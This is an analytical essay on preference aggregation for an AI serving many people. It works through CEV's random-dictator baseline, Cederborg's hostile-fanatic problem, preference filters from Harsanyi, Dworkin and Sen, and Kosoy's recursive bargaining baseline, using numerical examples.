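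The lottery baseline partly protects against threats. If it depends on what each delegate would really want to do as dictator, a delegate can't change it by announcing something it would regret carrying out. Wei Dai suggested also putting a floor under each delegate's utility function at the value of the lottery. Any outcome worse than the lottery then counts as equal to it, so threatening that outcome achieves nothing.

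But a delegate with such a floor treats a catastrophe as no worse than the lottery. If the lottery is worth 0 to it and the best outcome is worth 1, it will value an even gamble between the best outcome and the worst imaginable one at 0.5, and will prefer this gamble to a guaranteed outcome worth 0.4.

Neither protection helps against someone who would sincerely enjoy the catastrophe. That person's delegate doesn't need to threaten it, because the random-dictator lottery already includes a chance of it.

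### One hostile principal in a hundred

Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, built an argument on a tiny number of fanatics who believe that everyone else is a heretic and deserves the worst punishment possible. They hold this belief as a moral conviction, not as a tactic. In this scenario, every delegate represents its principal perfectly, and the parliament votes only once, on which AI to build next, because separate votes could lead to cycles.

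The fanatics' delegates plan to vote for the maximum punishment, but they would give up their small chance of getting it for a large chance of a lesser one. The heretics' delegates believe that even a few votes for the maximum punishment could bring it about. If that punishment is terrible enough, they would rather vote for the lesser one themselves. Nearly everyone then votes for the lesser punishment, and the AI carries it out.

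Cederborg points out that the lesser punishment can be arbitrarily bad, as long as the AI can think of something far worse. In his illustration, the AI creates 10^15 minds for each heretic, designs them so that the heretic cares about them as much as possible, and torments them for 10^15 subjective years.

A smaller example is easier to calculate with. There are 99 ordinary principals, who all want the same thing, and one hostile principal. If the lottery picks an ordinary principal, each of the 99 gets 1. If it picks the hostile one, he creates Hell for the others, which is worth −100 to each of them. Having nothing at all is worth 0. For an ordinary principal, the lottery is worth

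0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

All 99 would therefore accept an outcome worth 0, such as giving every resource to the hostile principal provided he does them no harm.

In Bostrom's version of the parliament, this fear has no basis. Without a deal, the ordinary plan would win by 99 votes to 1 and each of the 99 would get 1. They give this up to avoid a lottery that will never take place. Cederborg stresses that his argument needs the imagined lottery, but he doesn't think removing it is a solution, because any solid majority, however narrow, could then do whatever it liked to everyone else.

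Yudkowsky accepted the argument. In a 2023 note in Arbital's entry, he described much the same case, in which 1% of the population would prefer Hell for all but themselves and Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good. He wrote that this 1% could "steal the entire future", and that this was more than enough reason not to start from a random dictator. He added that anyone who could miss the problem, "potentially including Eliezer", isn't reliably smart enough to implement coherent extrapolated volition.

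### How much he can take

The 99 would accept 0, but they may not have to. If we set the hostile principal's utility at 0 for the ordinary plan and 1 for Hell, the lottery is worth 0.01 to him, and he will accept any deal worth at least that. The deal he needs depends on how much he values the handover, in which he gets all the resources and hurts nobody. The parties can also agree on a lottery between the handover and the ordinary plan.

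| Value of the handover to the hostile principal | Chance of a handover that he needs | What each of the 99 then gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.90 |
| 0.02 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 0 |
| 0.0099 | even 100% is too little | −0.01 |

In the first row, everyone would accept deals that give each of the 99 anything from 0 to 0.98. If we apply Nash's rule to all 100 principals separately, the product contains 99 ordinary gains and one hostile gain, so each of the 99 gets 0.97. If the 99 bargain as a single party, each gets about 0.49. The hostile principal gets everything only if he can make a take-it-or-leave-it demand.

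He might not even change the outcome in Bostrom's parliament. If he values the handover at 0.5, three votes for it, including his own, would give him an apparent 3% chance of it, which he prefers to a 1% chance of Hell. The ordinary plan then wins with the other 97 votes.

Bargaining skill can't help the 99 in the last row, because the other principal's utility function is exactly the reverse of theirs. Every loss to them is a proportional gain to him, so any outcome that gives them more than −0.01 gives him less than the lottery would. Any rule that guarantees all principals at least their lottery payoff must therefore leave the 99 at exactly −0.01. The guarantee to the hostile principal causes this loss, and dividing gains differently wouldn't help because there are no gains to divide.

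Cederborg's fanatics belong near the bottom of the table because he assumes that they give up the maximum punishment only if most of the heretics vote for the lesser one. The same parliament could do much better if the fanatics would accept less in exchange.

### Which premises matter

The example also depends on harm being cheaper than benefit. In his note, Yudkowsky says that a utility function has "negative skew" if an opponent can use the same resources to do much more harm than a friend could do good. Let f be the hostile share of the population, and suppose that Hell is H times as bad as the ordinary plan is good. For an ordinary principal the lottery is worth

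(1 − f) − f × H,

which is 0 when f = 1/(1 + H). If H is 100, just under 1% of the population is enough to cancel the whole benefit, so a single hostile principal in a hundred barely suffices. If Hell is only as bad as the ordinary plan is good, it takes half the population, and one hostile principal in a hundred reduces the value of the lottery only to 0.98.

For a single fanatic among eight billion people, H would have to be about eight billion. Cederborg's "tiny number" therefore requires utilities that are unbounded below or at least extraordinarily low. His 10^15 minds are one way to make utilities that low, since they let the AI multiply whatever a person cares about. Somebody who thinks nothing could be more than a thousand times as bad as a wonderful life is good should worry about one hostile person in a thousand, and much less about one in a billion.

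The outcomes don't have to be so extreme in small groups. A reviewer of Cederborg's post suggested an example with five people, cake and spanking, in which one of the five is a sadist. Here f is one fifth, so the spanking only has to be more than four times as bad as the cake is good.

Nobody in the example can leave, either. All 99 would rather have no AI, which is worth 0, than the lottery, so in ordinary bargaining they would refuse to take part. But nobody can escape an AI with power over the whole world, and Arbital's entry deliberately includes people who cannot refuse, such as young children and tribes that have never heard of AI.

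Suppose we forbid the dictator to leave anyone worse off than they would be without the AI. The lowest utility he can give the 99 is then 0, and the lottery's value rises from −0.01 to 0.99. To apply this limit, we have to know what would have happened otherwise. One attempt to specify that is Vanessa Kosoy's baseline, which uses the world without each person in turn.

Requiring everyone to prefer the result to a world without AI gives every fanatic a veto. In an online comment, Cederborg imagined two people who find any AI unacceptable if it neglects its duty to punish heretics. If each considers the other a heretic, no AI could satisfy both, so two such people among billions would be enough for the rule to reject every proposal.

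Cederborg also assumes that some people would remain hostile after extrapolation. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred loses his wish to kill Steve because he already disapproves of his own hatred. But someone who believes that heretics deserve eternal torment regards this as a moral truth and may have no wish to outgrow it. Learning more might still change that person's mind, but Cederborg's argument fails only if it would change the minds of nearly all such believers.

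Arbital's entry contains a safety check that could catch the rest. Yudkowsky designed it for a different case, in which 90% of humanity would happily own artificial people as slaves. The AI also extrapolates the wishes of those who contributed to building it, and they may veto the result. If they do, the AI starts again and leaves out every part of a person that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if it had unchecked power. The hostile principal would then lose his vote. But giving the builders a veto also gives people a motive to fight over who the builders are, which the proposal was meant to avoid.

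### Other rules

Cederborg's later paper, *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), looks for similar problems in AIs that follow the Condorcet criterion, which requires a voting rule to choose any option that would beat every other option in a one-on-one vote. A lone hostile principal is harmless under this criterion, because the ordinary plan beats Hell by 99 to 1. But if 51 of the 100 principals agree on a plan to torment the other 49, their plan beats every alternative and the AI has to carry it out. Under a random dictator, the victims would still have a 49% chance of escape. A variant by the researcher Scott Garrabrant lets people vote on lotteries as well as outcomes, but this doesn't help, because the 51 also prefer their plan to any lottery.

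Cederborg thinks these rules are all flawed because they give an individual no real influence over whether the AI adopts other people's preferences about her. He concludes that launching any AI that does what a group wants would be an extreme risk to almost every member of the group. His thought experiment doesn't support a conclusion that broad, because the size of the risk depends on the rule.

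The weighted sum that takes its units from the random dictator handles the 99 ordinary principals and the one hostile principal quite well. Each ordinary principal's unit is 1.01, the difference between 1 and −0.01, and the hostile principal's unit is 0.99. The hostile principal loses about 1 scaled unit under the ordinary plan, while the 99 together lose about 98 under the handover and 9,900 under Hell. The sum therefore picks the ordinary plan. It protects the 99 only because it doesn't guarantee the hostile principal the 0.01 he would get from the lottery, and the ordinary plan gives him 0.

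ROSE points have a guarantee of this kind, but for two people it is based only on outcomes that leave the other person no worse off than the fallback. This excludes Hell if the fallback is life without the AI, but not if it is the lottery itself. In the lottery case, with one ordinary and one hostile principal, the ordinary one starts from −49.5, and if their preferences are exact opposites, no agreement can make both better off than the lottery does.

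A designer who wants to keep the random dictator as a guarantee therefore has to limit what the dictator may do or which of his preferences count. Cederborg would ignore a preference about another person unless it expresses concern for her well-being or she approves of the AI taking it into account.

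## Leaving out preferences about other people

Cederborg's remedy keeps the aggregation rule but applies it to only part of what each principal wants. Philosophers and economists debated such filters long before anyone proposed one for an AI system, mostly because simply adding up everyone's satisfaction can justify persecution.

Bernard Williams imagined a majority so prejudiced that they find the mere presence of a small minority very disagreeable. A utilitarian might have to conclude that the minority should be removed. R. M. Hare, who defended utilitarianism, conceded that a Nazi's desire to be rid of Jews ought to prevail if it were intense enough to outweigh all their suffering, but he thought it obvious that no actual Nazi had such a desire. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, replies that large numbers can make up for weak desires. If each victim loses a thousand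 times what each persecutor gains, 1,001 persecutors per victim are enough to outweigh the loss. If we count the persecutors' gains at a tenth of their strength, just over 10,000 are enough. Chang concludes that a filter has to drop such satisfactions entirely, because discounting them only raises the number of persecutors needed.

### Where to draw the line

Harsanyi, whose theorem is the usual argument for weighted sums, wanted to leave some preferences out of the sum. He replaced people's actual preferences with their "true" ones, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a good state of mind for choosing. Some true preferences may still be malicious, so he also excluded those based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice. In his view, our duty to satisfy other people's wishes comes from goodwill towards them, and goodwill towards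 one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another out of spite. He held that the spiteful person still belongs to the moral community, "but not with his whole personality". Harsanyi knew he had no general test for which interests are legitimate, and thought a satisfactory theory of this would be a major step forward.

Ronald Dworkin proposed counting personal preferences and ignoring external ones. A preference is personal if it is for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, and external if it is about which goods and opportunities other people get. A white applicant may want a law school to exclude black students because this improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he despises them, which is an external one. Dworkin would ignore external preferences even when they are kind.

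Suppose Steve and Owen both want the only available scholarship, which is worth 5 to Steve and 8 to Owen. Steve's mother, Ruth, also wants Steve to have it, with a strength of 6, while Owen is an orphan. If we count Ruth's preference, Steve wins by 11 to 8. Dworkin objected that a person's chances would then depend on how much other people like him, which is not how treating everyone as equals should work.

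Dworkin called this a form of double counting. H. L. A. Hart answered that ignoring external preferences looks more like undercounting the people who hold them, and Chang agrees that the double-counting charge assumes what it is meant to prove. Dworkin's other argument concerns political beliefs. A Nazi believes some people's wishes should count for less. A decision-maker that weighs everyone's wishes equally must regard this belief as false, so it would be odd to treat the belief as one more taste to satisfy. But this argument doesn't apply to Ruth, who has no theory that her son matters more than Owen. Chang would exclude her preference anyway, because it is partial and the sum is supposed to be impartial.

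Robert Goodin called such filtering "laundering preferences", and tried to justify it by people's own preferences. If a man wishes he didn't hate his neighbour, ignoring the hatred respects that wish. People might also agree to give up their meddlesome wishes if everyone else did the same. It is harder to justify ignoring the preferences of a sadist who is content with them. Goodin argued that humiliating a man is more satisfying than kicking a dog only because society recognises the man's greater dignity, so the sadist implicitly wants public policy to uphold that dignity. But the sadist could want his victim to have dignity in general without being protected from him.

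Cederborg's rule counts a preference about someone only if it shows concern for that person or has that person's approval. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* applies this rule to every member of the group. Unlike the other filters, the rule gives people some control over whether preferences about them count.

### One son, four careers

Suppose a decision-maker has to choose a career for Steve on behalf of three principals: Steve, his mother Ruth, and his cousin Victor, who envies him. Ruth wants Steve to be safe and settled, and she also believes God requires one of her sons to become a priest. Neither Ruth nor Victor has anything of their own at stake. All utilities are on a common scale and weighted equally.

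| Career | Steve's own wishes | Ruth's love | Ruth's religious duty | Victor's envy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-sea diver | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clerk | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Priest | 2 | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| No job | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The filters give these totals:

| What counts | Diver | Clerk | Priest | No job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10 | 12 | 17 | **20** |
| Everything except malice and envy (Harsanyi) | 10 | 12 | **17** | 0 |
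| Personal preferences only (Dworkin) | **10** | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Concern for Steve, or what he approves of (Cederborg) | 10 | **12** | 8 | 0 |

All three filters protect Steve from Victor, but they treat Ruth's preferences differently. Harsanyi's exclusion keeps both her love and her sense of duty, since neither is hostile. He later accepted Dworkin's view that all external preferences should be excluded, which would make Steve a diver. Cederborg's rule excludes Ruth's religious duty if Steve doesn't approve of it, but counts her love even if he resents it, because a preference has to meet only one of the rule's two conditions. Her love is then enough to make Steve a clerk, even though he is an adult who wants to dive. He could dive if the rule required both conditions.

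Requiring both would be a mistake if Steve were six and the question were whether to take him to the dentist. Dworkin's filter has the same problem, because it ignores a parent's preferences about a child and counts only the child's own. We could instead ask what Steve would want if he knew all the facts and reasoned with the greatest possible care, which Harsanyi calls his true preferences, but it is hard to say how far those would still be the preferences of a six-year-old.

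Religious duty causes trouble too. If Ruth thinks that becoming a priest will save Steve's soul, she wants him to become one out of concern for his well-being as she understands it. Under Cederborg's rule, the priesthood would then score 17 and win.

Dworkin's version of the filter can exclude the duty even if it is Steve's own, though it seems obvious that it should then count. Dworkin said that a person's preference for having less of a good so that others can have more is parasitic on a moral theory and may not count either. Chang thinks this goes too far, because a planner who ignored the preference would have a reason to push an ascetic to consume more, or to stop environmentalists from spending their time on recycling. Chang would count moral convictions about how to live one's own life and ignore those about how other people should live.

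The first table also gives the decision-maker information it wouldn't normally have. Ruth's utility function assigns 15 to the priesthood but doesn't show that 6 of this is love and 9 is duty. Every filter depends on knowing why people want what they want, and no list of their choices or bets is sure to reveal it. Dworkin faced this problem with voting, since a ballot doesn't separate a voter's personal preferences from external ones. He proposed giving people rights that a majority can't override in areas where external preferences seem likely to decide the vote. These rights limit the outcomes a vote can produce without filtering anyone's preferences.

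### Two readers and one book

If you want pink walls, society should let you have them even if most people would like your walls to be white. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) uses this example to introduce the idea of a protected sphere, and shows that even a very weak version of it can conflict with Pareto efficiency.

His theorem places three conditions on the rule. The rule must work whatever preferences people have. If everyone prefers one outcome to another, the rule must rank the preferred outcome higher. And at least two people must each have a protected sphere, meaning at least one pair of outcomes that the rule ranks by that person's preference alone. Any rule that meets all three conditions will sometimes rank outcomes in a circle.

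Sen's example has a prude, a lewd man and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The lewd man would like to read it, but he would get even more enjoyment from the prude's discomfort at reading it. The prude doesn't want to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd man enjoy it. The following numbers fit the story.

| Outcome | Lewd man, for himself | Lewd man, about the prude | Prude, for himself | Prude, about the lewd man |
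|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lewd man reads | 2 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| Prude reads | 0 | 5 | −2 | 0 |
| Nobody reads | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The lewd man should decide between reading the book himself and nobody reading it, and he prefers to read it. The prude should decide between reading it himself and nobody reading it, and he prefers that nobody does. So the lewd man reading ranks above nobody reading, which ranks above the prude reading. But both men prefer the prude reading (5 and −2) to the lewd man reading (2 and −5), so the ranking is circular.

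The unfiltered sum is −3 if the lewd man reads the book, 3 if the prude reads it and 0 if nobody does. Maximizing this sum therefore requires the prude to read a book he would rather leave alone, which violates his protected sphere.

Dworkin's filter changes the totals to 2, −2 and 0, so the lewd man reads. Both spheres are safe, but both men would have preferred the prude to read, so the filter gives up Pareto efficiency as measured by their actual preferences. Equivalently, it gives up the first premise, because it no longer accepts whatever preferences people have.

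Harsanyi's exclusion removes the lewd man's malicious wish to see the prude squirm. If the prude's distress is moral disapproval rather than spite, and we still count it, the totals are −3, −2 and 0, so nobody reads. This outcome is Pareto efficient even by the men's actual preferences, but the lewd man loses his protected sphere. Cederborg's rule gives the same result if the prude objects because he fears the book will harm the lewd man. If the prude instead can't bear the thought of someone enjoying the book, and the lewd man doesn't approve of counting this objection, the lewd man reads.

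Goodin's idea that people would agree to drop their meddlesome wishes doesn't help here. If both dropped them, the lewd man would read the book, and both would think themselves worse off than if they had kept meddling.

Allan Gibbard's solution was to let people trade their rights. The prude could promise to read the book if the lewd man promised not to, and nobody would have violated anyone's sphere. Sen objected that personal rights then give way to the Pareto principle whenever the two conflict. Chang answers that they give way only when the rights' holders care more about something else. Sen also doubted that the lewd man could make sure the prude read the book. This is a good reason to expect few such contracts, but it doesn't show that enforceable ones would have bad results.

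The approval clause in Cederborg's rule allows a similar trade. If each man approves of counting the other's preference on condition that the other does the same, the decision-maker uses the unfiltered sum again, and the prude reads the book. But if people can trade their approval, others can extort it. Bob could threaten to use the device on Alice unless she approves of counting his hostile preferences. A designer would have to ignore approval given under threat, which requires a way to recognise threats.

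Chang's own proposal is to give unanimous preferences priority and use fairness to settle disagreements. In the book example, we could first rule out the lewd man reading, because both men prefer the prude to read, and then apply Dworkin's filter to the other two outcomes. The filter picks nobody reading, which scores 0, over the prude reading, which scores −2. Oddly, if the prude were unable to read, the same procedure would give the lewd man the book, so he loses it because of an option that isn't chosen. Chang accepts that his proposals violate some conditions that theorists often impose, but argues that these conditions are too strict.

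Changing the definition of freedom doesn't remove the conflict either. List (2004) argues in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* that Philip Pettit's republican account of freedom is formally very similar to Sen's and runs into a version of the same paradox. According to the website Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung has extended Sen's result to people who understand and describe the same events differently.

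### Boundaries

Sen's theorem takes the protected spheres as given. The AI researcher Andrew Critch has tried to explain where they come from without appealing to preferences, in a series of posts on "boundaries". A boundary, like a cell membrane, a person's skin or a garden fence, separates a living system from its surroundings and limits how they affect each other. In the ideal case, the outside affects the inside only through the boundary, so an observer who knows the state of the boundary can't predict the inside any better by also looking at the outside. Whether a boundary exists is a question about causes, so we can investigate it without asking anyone what they want.

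Critch is mainly interested in bargaining, where boundaries could help to choose the disagreement point. If Alice and Bob don't reach an agreement, the natural fallback is that neither crosses the other's boundary. Bob can still do his own project, but he can't use the device on Alice because that would cross her boundary. Nash's rule then divides the gains as it did before he had the device, however much he would enjoy using it. The filters would need information about his motives to achieve this.

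But people cross each other's boundaries all the time, through light, noise, germs and conversation, and a polluted well harms Alice through water that she chose to drink. We could allow crossings that people consent to or that do no harm, but consent depends on preferences, and harm has to be measured against a baseline. Some serious harm doesn't cross a boundary. If Bob owns the only well in a desert, he can ruin Alice by keeping his gate shut. So boundaries give a plausible answer for the device, but they leave much of the argument about rights unresolved.

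### What gets through a filter

Within its limits, filtering works well against hostile preferences. When Bob and Alice split 100 and Bob's utility was his own money minus hers, Nash's rule gave him 75. If we ignore his preference about her money, each gets 50. Filtering also helps in the parliament with 99 ordinary principals and one hostile one, because the hostile principal can no longer choose Hell if he becomes dictator.

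But it is often possible to restate a hostile preference as a personal one. Chang notes that Dworkin never says what counts as a "good". If the definition is broad enough to include the pleasure of seeing others fail, every external preference is also personal. Victor could say that he just wants to work in an office without Steve. Chang would count a wish not to come across pornography in public, provided it is about one's own experience and not about how others should live, and a bigot could say the same about meeting members of a minority in the street. (He might be sincere; principals who lie about their preferences are a problem for every rule.)

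People can also express hostile preferences as concern for those they would harm. Cederborg thinks his rule removes the threat of the worst punishment on essentially any common-sense reading of its terms. An inquisitor who tortures heretics to save their souls would say he is acting for their well-being, and he might believe it. To exclude his preference, the designer needs a theory of well-being that overrules his, and some principals will reject that theory.

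A filter may also exclude preferences we need. Suppose Steve is a burglar. His neighbours' wish to see him in prison isn't concern for his well-being, and he is unlikely to approve of it. They can still ask for their own homes to be safe, and locking him up may be the best way to achieve that. The case of a stranger who wants Steve stopped for the neighbours' sake is less clear. The stranger's preference shows concern for the neighbours, but it is also about Steve, and Cederborg's rule doesn't specify which description matters.

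Animals and others who aren't principals depend entirely on other people's preferences about them. Dworkin's filter would ignore a vegan's wish to protect cows as well as a sadist's wish to hurt them. Cederborg's rule covers only preferences about individuals in the group the AI serves, so if cows aren't in the group, both wishes count in full.

None of the filters does much about threats from people with ordinary preferences. Suppose Bob gets 1 unit of pleasure from using the device. Under the CoCo value, ignoring this pleasure lowers his payoff by only half a unit, because almost all of his share comes from the harm he could do rather than from his malice. Under the equilibrium fallback, ignoring it makes him indifferent to using the device, so his share is undetermined. The filter works much better with the ROSE value, under which the device raises Bob's payoff only because he enjoys using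 it. If he would get 60 units of pleasure from using it, the filter lowers his payoff from 100 to 40 and raises Alice's from −10 to 50.

Bob is still malicious when the decision-maker ignores his malice. If he is free to walk away, he can do his own project, use the device and get 100 by his own standards, so he has no reason to accept 40. The filtered rule guarantees him his maximin payoff only under a utility function that leaves out his malice. The result is therefore enforceable only if someone other than Bob controls the device.

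## A baseline that asks what would happen without each person

Vanessa Kosoy, who researches the mathematics of AI alignment, proposed a rule that changes the disagreement point instead of filtering anyone's preferences. She meant it for AI systems with several users, and it doesn't require the users to be able to pay one another.

Kosoy first rejected two simpler baselines. One is each person's maximin payoff, which assumes that billions of other people are all devoted to making that person's life as bad as possible. The other is a world without any people. If a single principal wants nobody to exist, that world is already his ideal, so bargaining can't move away from it without making him worse off. Kosoy had used everyone's death as the baseline in an earlier discussion, and had suggested removing extreme principals before the bargaining. A commenter asked what rule would decide who was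 too extreme, and nobody had a good answer.

### The recursion

Her new baseline comes from smaller groups. For one person, the best outcome is whatever that person likes best. For a larger group P:

1. For each member j, find the best outcome for the group without j, in a world where j doesn't exist.
2. Set each member's baseline to the lowest payoff that this member gets in any of those outcomes. In symbols, d_i is the minimum, over all j in P, of i's payoff in the best outcome for P without j. If a smaller group has several equally good outcomes, use the one that is worst for i.
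3. Apply the Nash bargaining solution from these baselines.

Setting i's baseline using only the world without i can produce baselines that no outcome satisfies, even though that world usually gives the lowest payoff. Suppose two sisters, Jane and Mary, have one cottage between them. Each values the other having it at 1, having it herself at 0.5 and leaving it empty at 0. In a world without Jane, Mary takes the cottage, which is worth 1 by Jane's standards, and the reverse holds in a world without Mary. Both baselines would therefore be 1, but no arrangement gives both sisters 1.

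With the minimum, both baselines are 0.5, and the sisters toss a coin for an average of 0.75 each. The minimum always avoids the problem, because the best outcome for the group without Jane by definition gives everybody at least their baseline. The argument assumes that the AI could bring that outcome about.

### One principal who wants nobody to exist

Kosoy tested the rule on n selfish people and one hostile principal, Victor. Each selfish person has a utility of 1 if they exist and 0 otherwise. Victor's utility is minus the number of people who exist, including himself.

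When n = 1, there is one selfish person, whom we can call Steve. In a world without Steve, the AI acts for Victor alone, and Victor would rather not exist either, so both get 0. In a world without Victor, Steve exists, so Steve gets 1 and Victor gets −1. The baselines are therefore 0 for Steve and −1 for Victor. Victor stays out of existence, which he prefers and which harms nobody. If Steve exists with probability p, he gains p and Victor gains 1 − p relative to their baselines. The product of these gains, p(1 − p), is largest at p = 1/2.

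The case n = 2 adds Dora, who is as selfish as Steve. The world without Steve and the world without Dora each contain one selfish person and Victor, so the result for n = 1 applies to both.

| World | Steve | Dora | Victor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without Steve | 0 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| Without Dora | 1/2 | 0 | −1/2 |
| Without Victor | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Baseline (lowest) | 0 | 0 | −2 |

If Steve and Dora each exist with probability p, the product of the gains is p × p × (2 − 2p), which is largest at p = 2/3.

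Each selfish person's baseline is 0, their utility if they did not exist. Victor's is −n, because all n selfish people would still exist without him. If each selfish person exists with probability p, the rule maximises pⁿ × n(1 − p), which gives p = n/(n + 1), as Kosoy found. With 99 selfish people, each exists with probability 0.99.

One commenter worried that the proposal makes it acceptable to "disappear" people. Kosoy replied that this happens only if enough people want it strongly enough. But in her example, Victor alone is enough to give each of the others a 1% chance of not existing.

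### Devices and spite

Kosoy wrote that, as far as she could tell, threats don't affect the outcome. A short argument supports this claim when the harm is unconditional and nobody enjoys inflicting it. If Alice belongs to a group, Bob's device only adds options that are worse for her and no better for anyone else, which Nash bargaining never picks. If Alice isn't in the group, she doesn't exist in that scenario, so Bob can't use the device on her. The device therefore doesn't change any group's best outcome or anyone's baseline.

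Suppose not existing is worth 0 to both Alice and Bob. In the world without Alice, Bob does his own project and gets 40. In the world without Bob, both get 0. Both baselines are 0, so Alice and Bob split the 90 from the shared project equally, whether or not Bob has the device. Bob gets 45 even if he enjoys using the device, as long as he enjoys it less than Alice suffers.

Bob also gains nothing from spite in the division of 100. When his utility was his own money minus Alice's, Nash's rule gave him 75. Under Kosoy's rule, his baseline is the world without him, in which Alice has all 100 and his utility function gives −100. The rule maximises u1 × (200 − 2u1), where u1 is Alice's money, and gives each of them 50. Doubling his spite lowers his baseline further but still leaves him with 50.

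But the rule also ignores some fallbacks that Bob could fairly claim. If his own project were worth 60 to him, his baseline would still be 0 and he would still get 45, which is less than he could get by himself. One fix, which Kosoy suggested for a different version of the rule, is to discard every outcome that gives somebody less than their maximin payoff. Bob would then get 60 and Alice 30.

### A principal who enjoys tormenting people

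Kosoy didn't work out the case where the random-dictator baseline failed, but her definition is precise enough to apply to it. Let each selfish person get a utility of 1 if left free, 0 if absent and −100 if tormented, and let Victor get 1 for each person he torments.

In the world without Victor, everyone is free and he gets 0. He can't do worse than that, so 0 is his baseline. Each selfish person's baseline is also 0, from their own absence. If Victor torments each of them with probability t, each gets (1 − t) − 100t = 1 − 101t, and Victor gets nt on average. The product

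(1 − 101t)ⁿ × nt

is largest when t = 1/(101(n + 1)), which leaves each selfish person with n/(n + 1).

For n = 99, Victor torments each person with probability 1 in 10,100, and each keeps 0.99. The random-dictator lottery was worth −0.01 to them, and a worse torment lowered that payoff without limit. Here, Victor gains nothing from a crueller wish. If torment were worth −1,000,000 instead of −100, he would get to use it about 10,000 times less often, and the others would still keep 0.99.

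The protection is weak for someone with many enemies. In the earlier discussion, Kosoy worried that Nash bargaining might leave infamous people only slightly better off than dead, because millions of others want unpleasant things to happen to them. Suppose Steve faces m principals who care only about tormenting him. Everyone's baseline is 0, and Steve ends up with 1/(m + 1) of what a free life is worth to him, or about a millionth if he has a million enemies.

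Kosoy thought it might be better to use the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which gives everyone the same fraction of the most they could gain over the baseline. Steve would then keep half, whether he had one enemy or a million. But each of the 99 would also lose half of their payoff because of Victor alone, since the rule gives him the same fraction as everyone else.

### The version in which nobody is absent

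Asking an AI to imagine worlds without its users is awkward, so Kosoy also described a version in which everyone is still there. "The group without Steve" then means that the AI optimises for everyone except Steve.

This baseline changes the torment example. When the AI optimises for everyone except Steve, Victor still wants Steve tormented and the other selfish people don't care. The AI therefore has Steve tormented for certain, so Steve's baseline is −100. The same is true of every other selfish person. Victor's baseline is still 0, because the AI leaves everyone free when it optimises for the group without him.

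If Victor torments each person with probability t, each selfish person now gains (1 − 101t) + 100 = 101(1 − t) over the baseline. The rule maximises (1 − t)ⁿ × t, apart from constant factors, so t = 1/(n + 1) and each selfish person gets

1 − 101/(n + 1).

For n = 99 this is −0.01, the same as under the random-dictator lottery. The two values are equal for every n, because under the lottery Victor also torments everyone with probability 1/(n + 1). A little concern for Steve among the others wouldn't protect him, because tormenting him would still be the way for the smaller group to satisfy Victor with the least loss of utility.

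Kosoy recognised that this version can give people baselines worse than death. Discarding outcomes that give anyone less than their maximin payoff (the most they can guarantee themselves whatever others do) helps if people can protect themselves. If each could secure 0 alone, each baseline would rise to 0 and the result would return to 0.99. But if Victor can torment them whatever they do, their maximin payoffs are −100 and discarding those outcomes changes nothing.

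She still considered the version threat-resistant, in the sense that the mechanism itself gives nobody an incentive to harm people, though that isn't quite true of Bob's device. When the AI optimises for Bob alone, he is indifferent to using the device, so the definition takes the tied outcome that is worst for Alice. This lowers Alice's baseline by 100, and with side payments she loses 50 to Bob. If using the device cost him even a cent, the tie and his gain would both disappear. Diffractor's equilibrium fallback was just as sensitive to such a small change.

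### What a world without someone is

The original version avoids these results only by comparing the real world with worlds in which people are missing. "Without Bob" could mean that he was never born or that he vanishes today, and the choice affects the result. Suppose he has installed the mechanism that costs Alice 100 unless she pays 30. If he was never born, the mechanism doesn't exist, and he and Alice still get 45 each. If he vanishes today, the mechanism remains, so Alice still has to pay 30. Her baseline falls to −30, and Bob gets 60.

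Removing someone from the past can also remove other principals whom the recursion must include. Without Ruth, for example, her son Steve would never have been born.

The rule also depends on how much each person minds not existing. Suppose Alice values not existing at −100, while Bob still values it at 0. The baselines are then −100 and 0, and the split is −5 for Alice and 95 for Bob. Alice ends up 50 worse off than before because she minds not existing more than Bob does, even though nobody has threatened her life. If both minded equally, each would get 45 again.

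In reply to comments, Kosoy agreed that it might be better to discount "nosy" preferences, such as Alice's wishes about Bob's life that conflict with his own. Her earlier proposal did this in two rounds of bargaining. In the first, the AI replaces each person's utility function with one that assumes everyone else's experiences are already to that person's liking. Victor then has no reason to ask for anyone's torment, and the selfish people all go free. The second round restores the original utility functions and uses the first result as its disagreement point. Victor can't gain more without making somebody worse off, so each selfish person keeps 1. A commenter pointed out that someone might want to live through another person's suffering in every detail, and the first round wouldn't remove that wish because it concerns his own experience. Kosoy hoped a better theory could close this gap but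 didn't have one.

### Averages and minimums

Another commenter thought the recursion looked like the Shapley value, which also considers what smaller groups could achieve. Kosoy saw a huge difference, because the Shapley value assumes transferable utility and her rule doesn't.

The resemblance is closer than that reply suggests. Vidal-Puga (2003), *A bargaining approach to the consistent value for NTU games*, gives a recursive formula that also builds each group's result from the groups with one member removed. When utility is transferable, the formula produces the Shapley value, in which a player's value is an average of several numbers: what the player adds to the total by joining last, and the player's value in each group that lacks one of the others. Kosoy takes a minimum where this formula takes an average, then uses the result as the starting point for bargaining.

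Transferable utility isn't essential to the older approach either. In *Bargaining and Value*, Hart and Mas-Colell (1996) analysed a procedure in which a randomly chosen player makes a proposal. If anyone rejects it, there is some chance that the proposer drops out with a payoff of 0 and the rest carry on. Their theory yields the Shapley value when utility is transferable, Nash's solution when only the whole group can achieve anything, and a more general value in other cases. But a player who drops out gets 0 whatever the others do next, so the procedure can't represent a Victor who still cares what happens to them.

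Taking the minimum discards much of the information about what smaller groups can produce. In Ray and Vohra's example, three people together can produce 1, the first two can produce 0.8 without the third, and no other smaller group can produce anything. Each person gets 0 in at least one smaller group, so all three baselines are 0 and each person receives a third, although the first two could get 0.4 each by leaving. The Shapley value gives the first two about 0.47 each and the third about 0.07.

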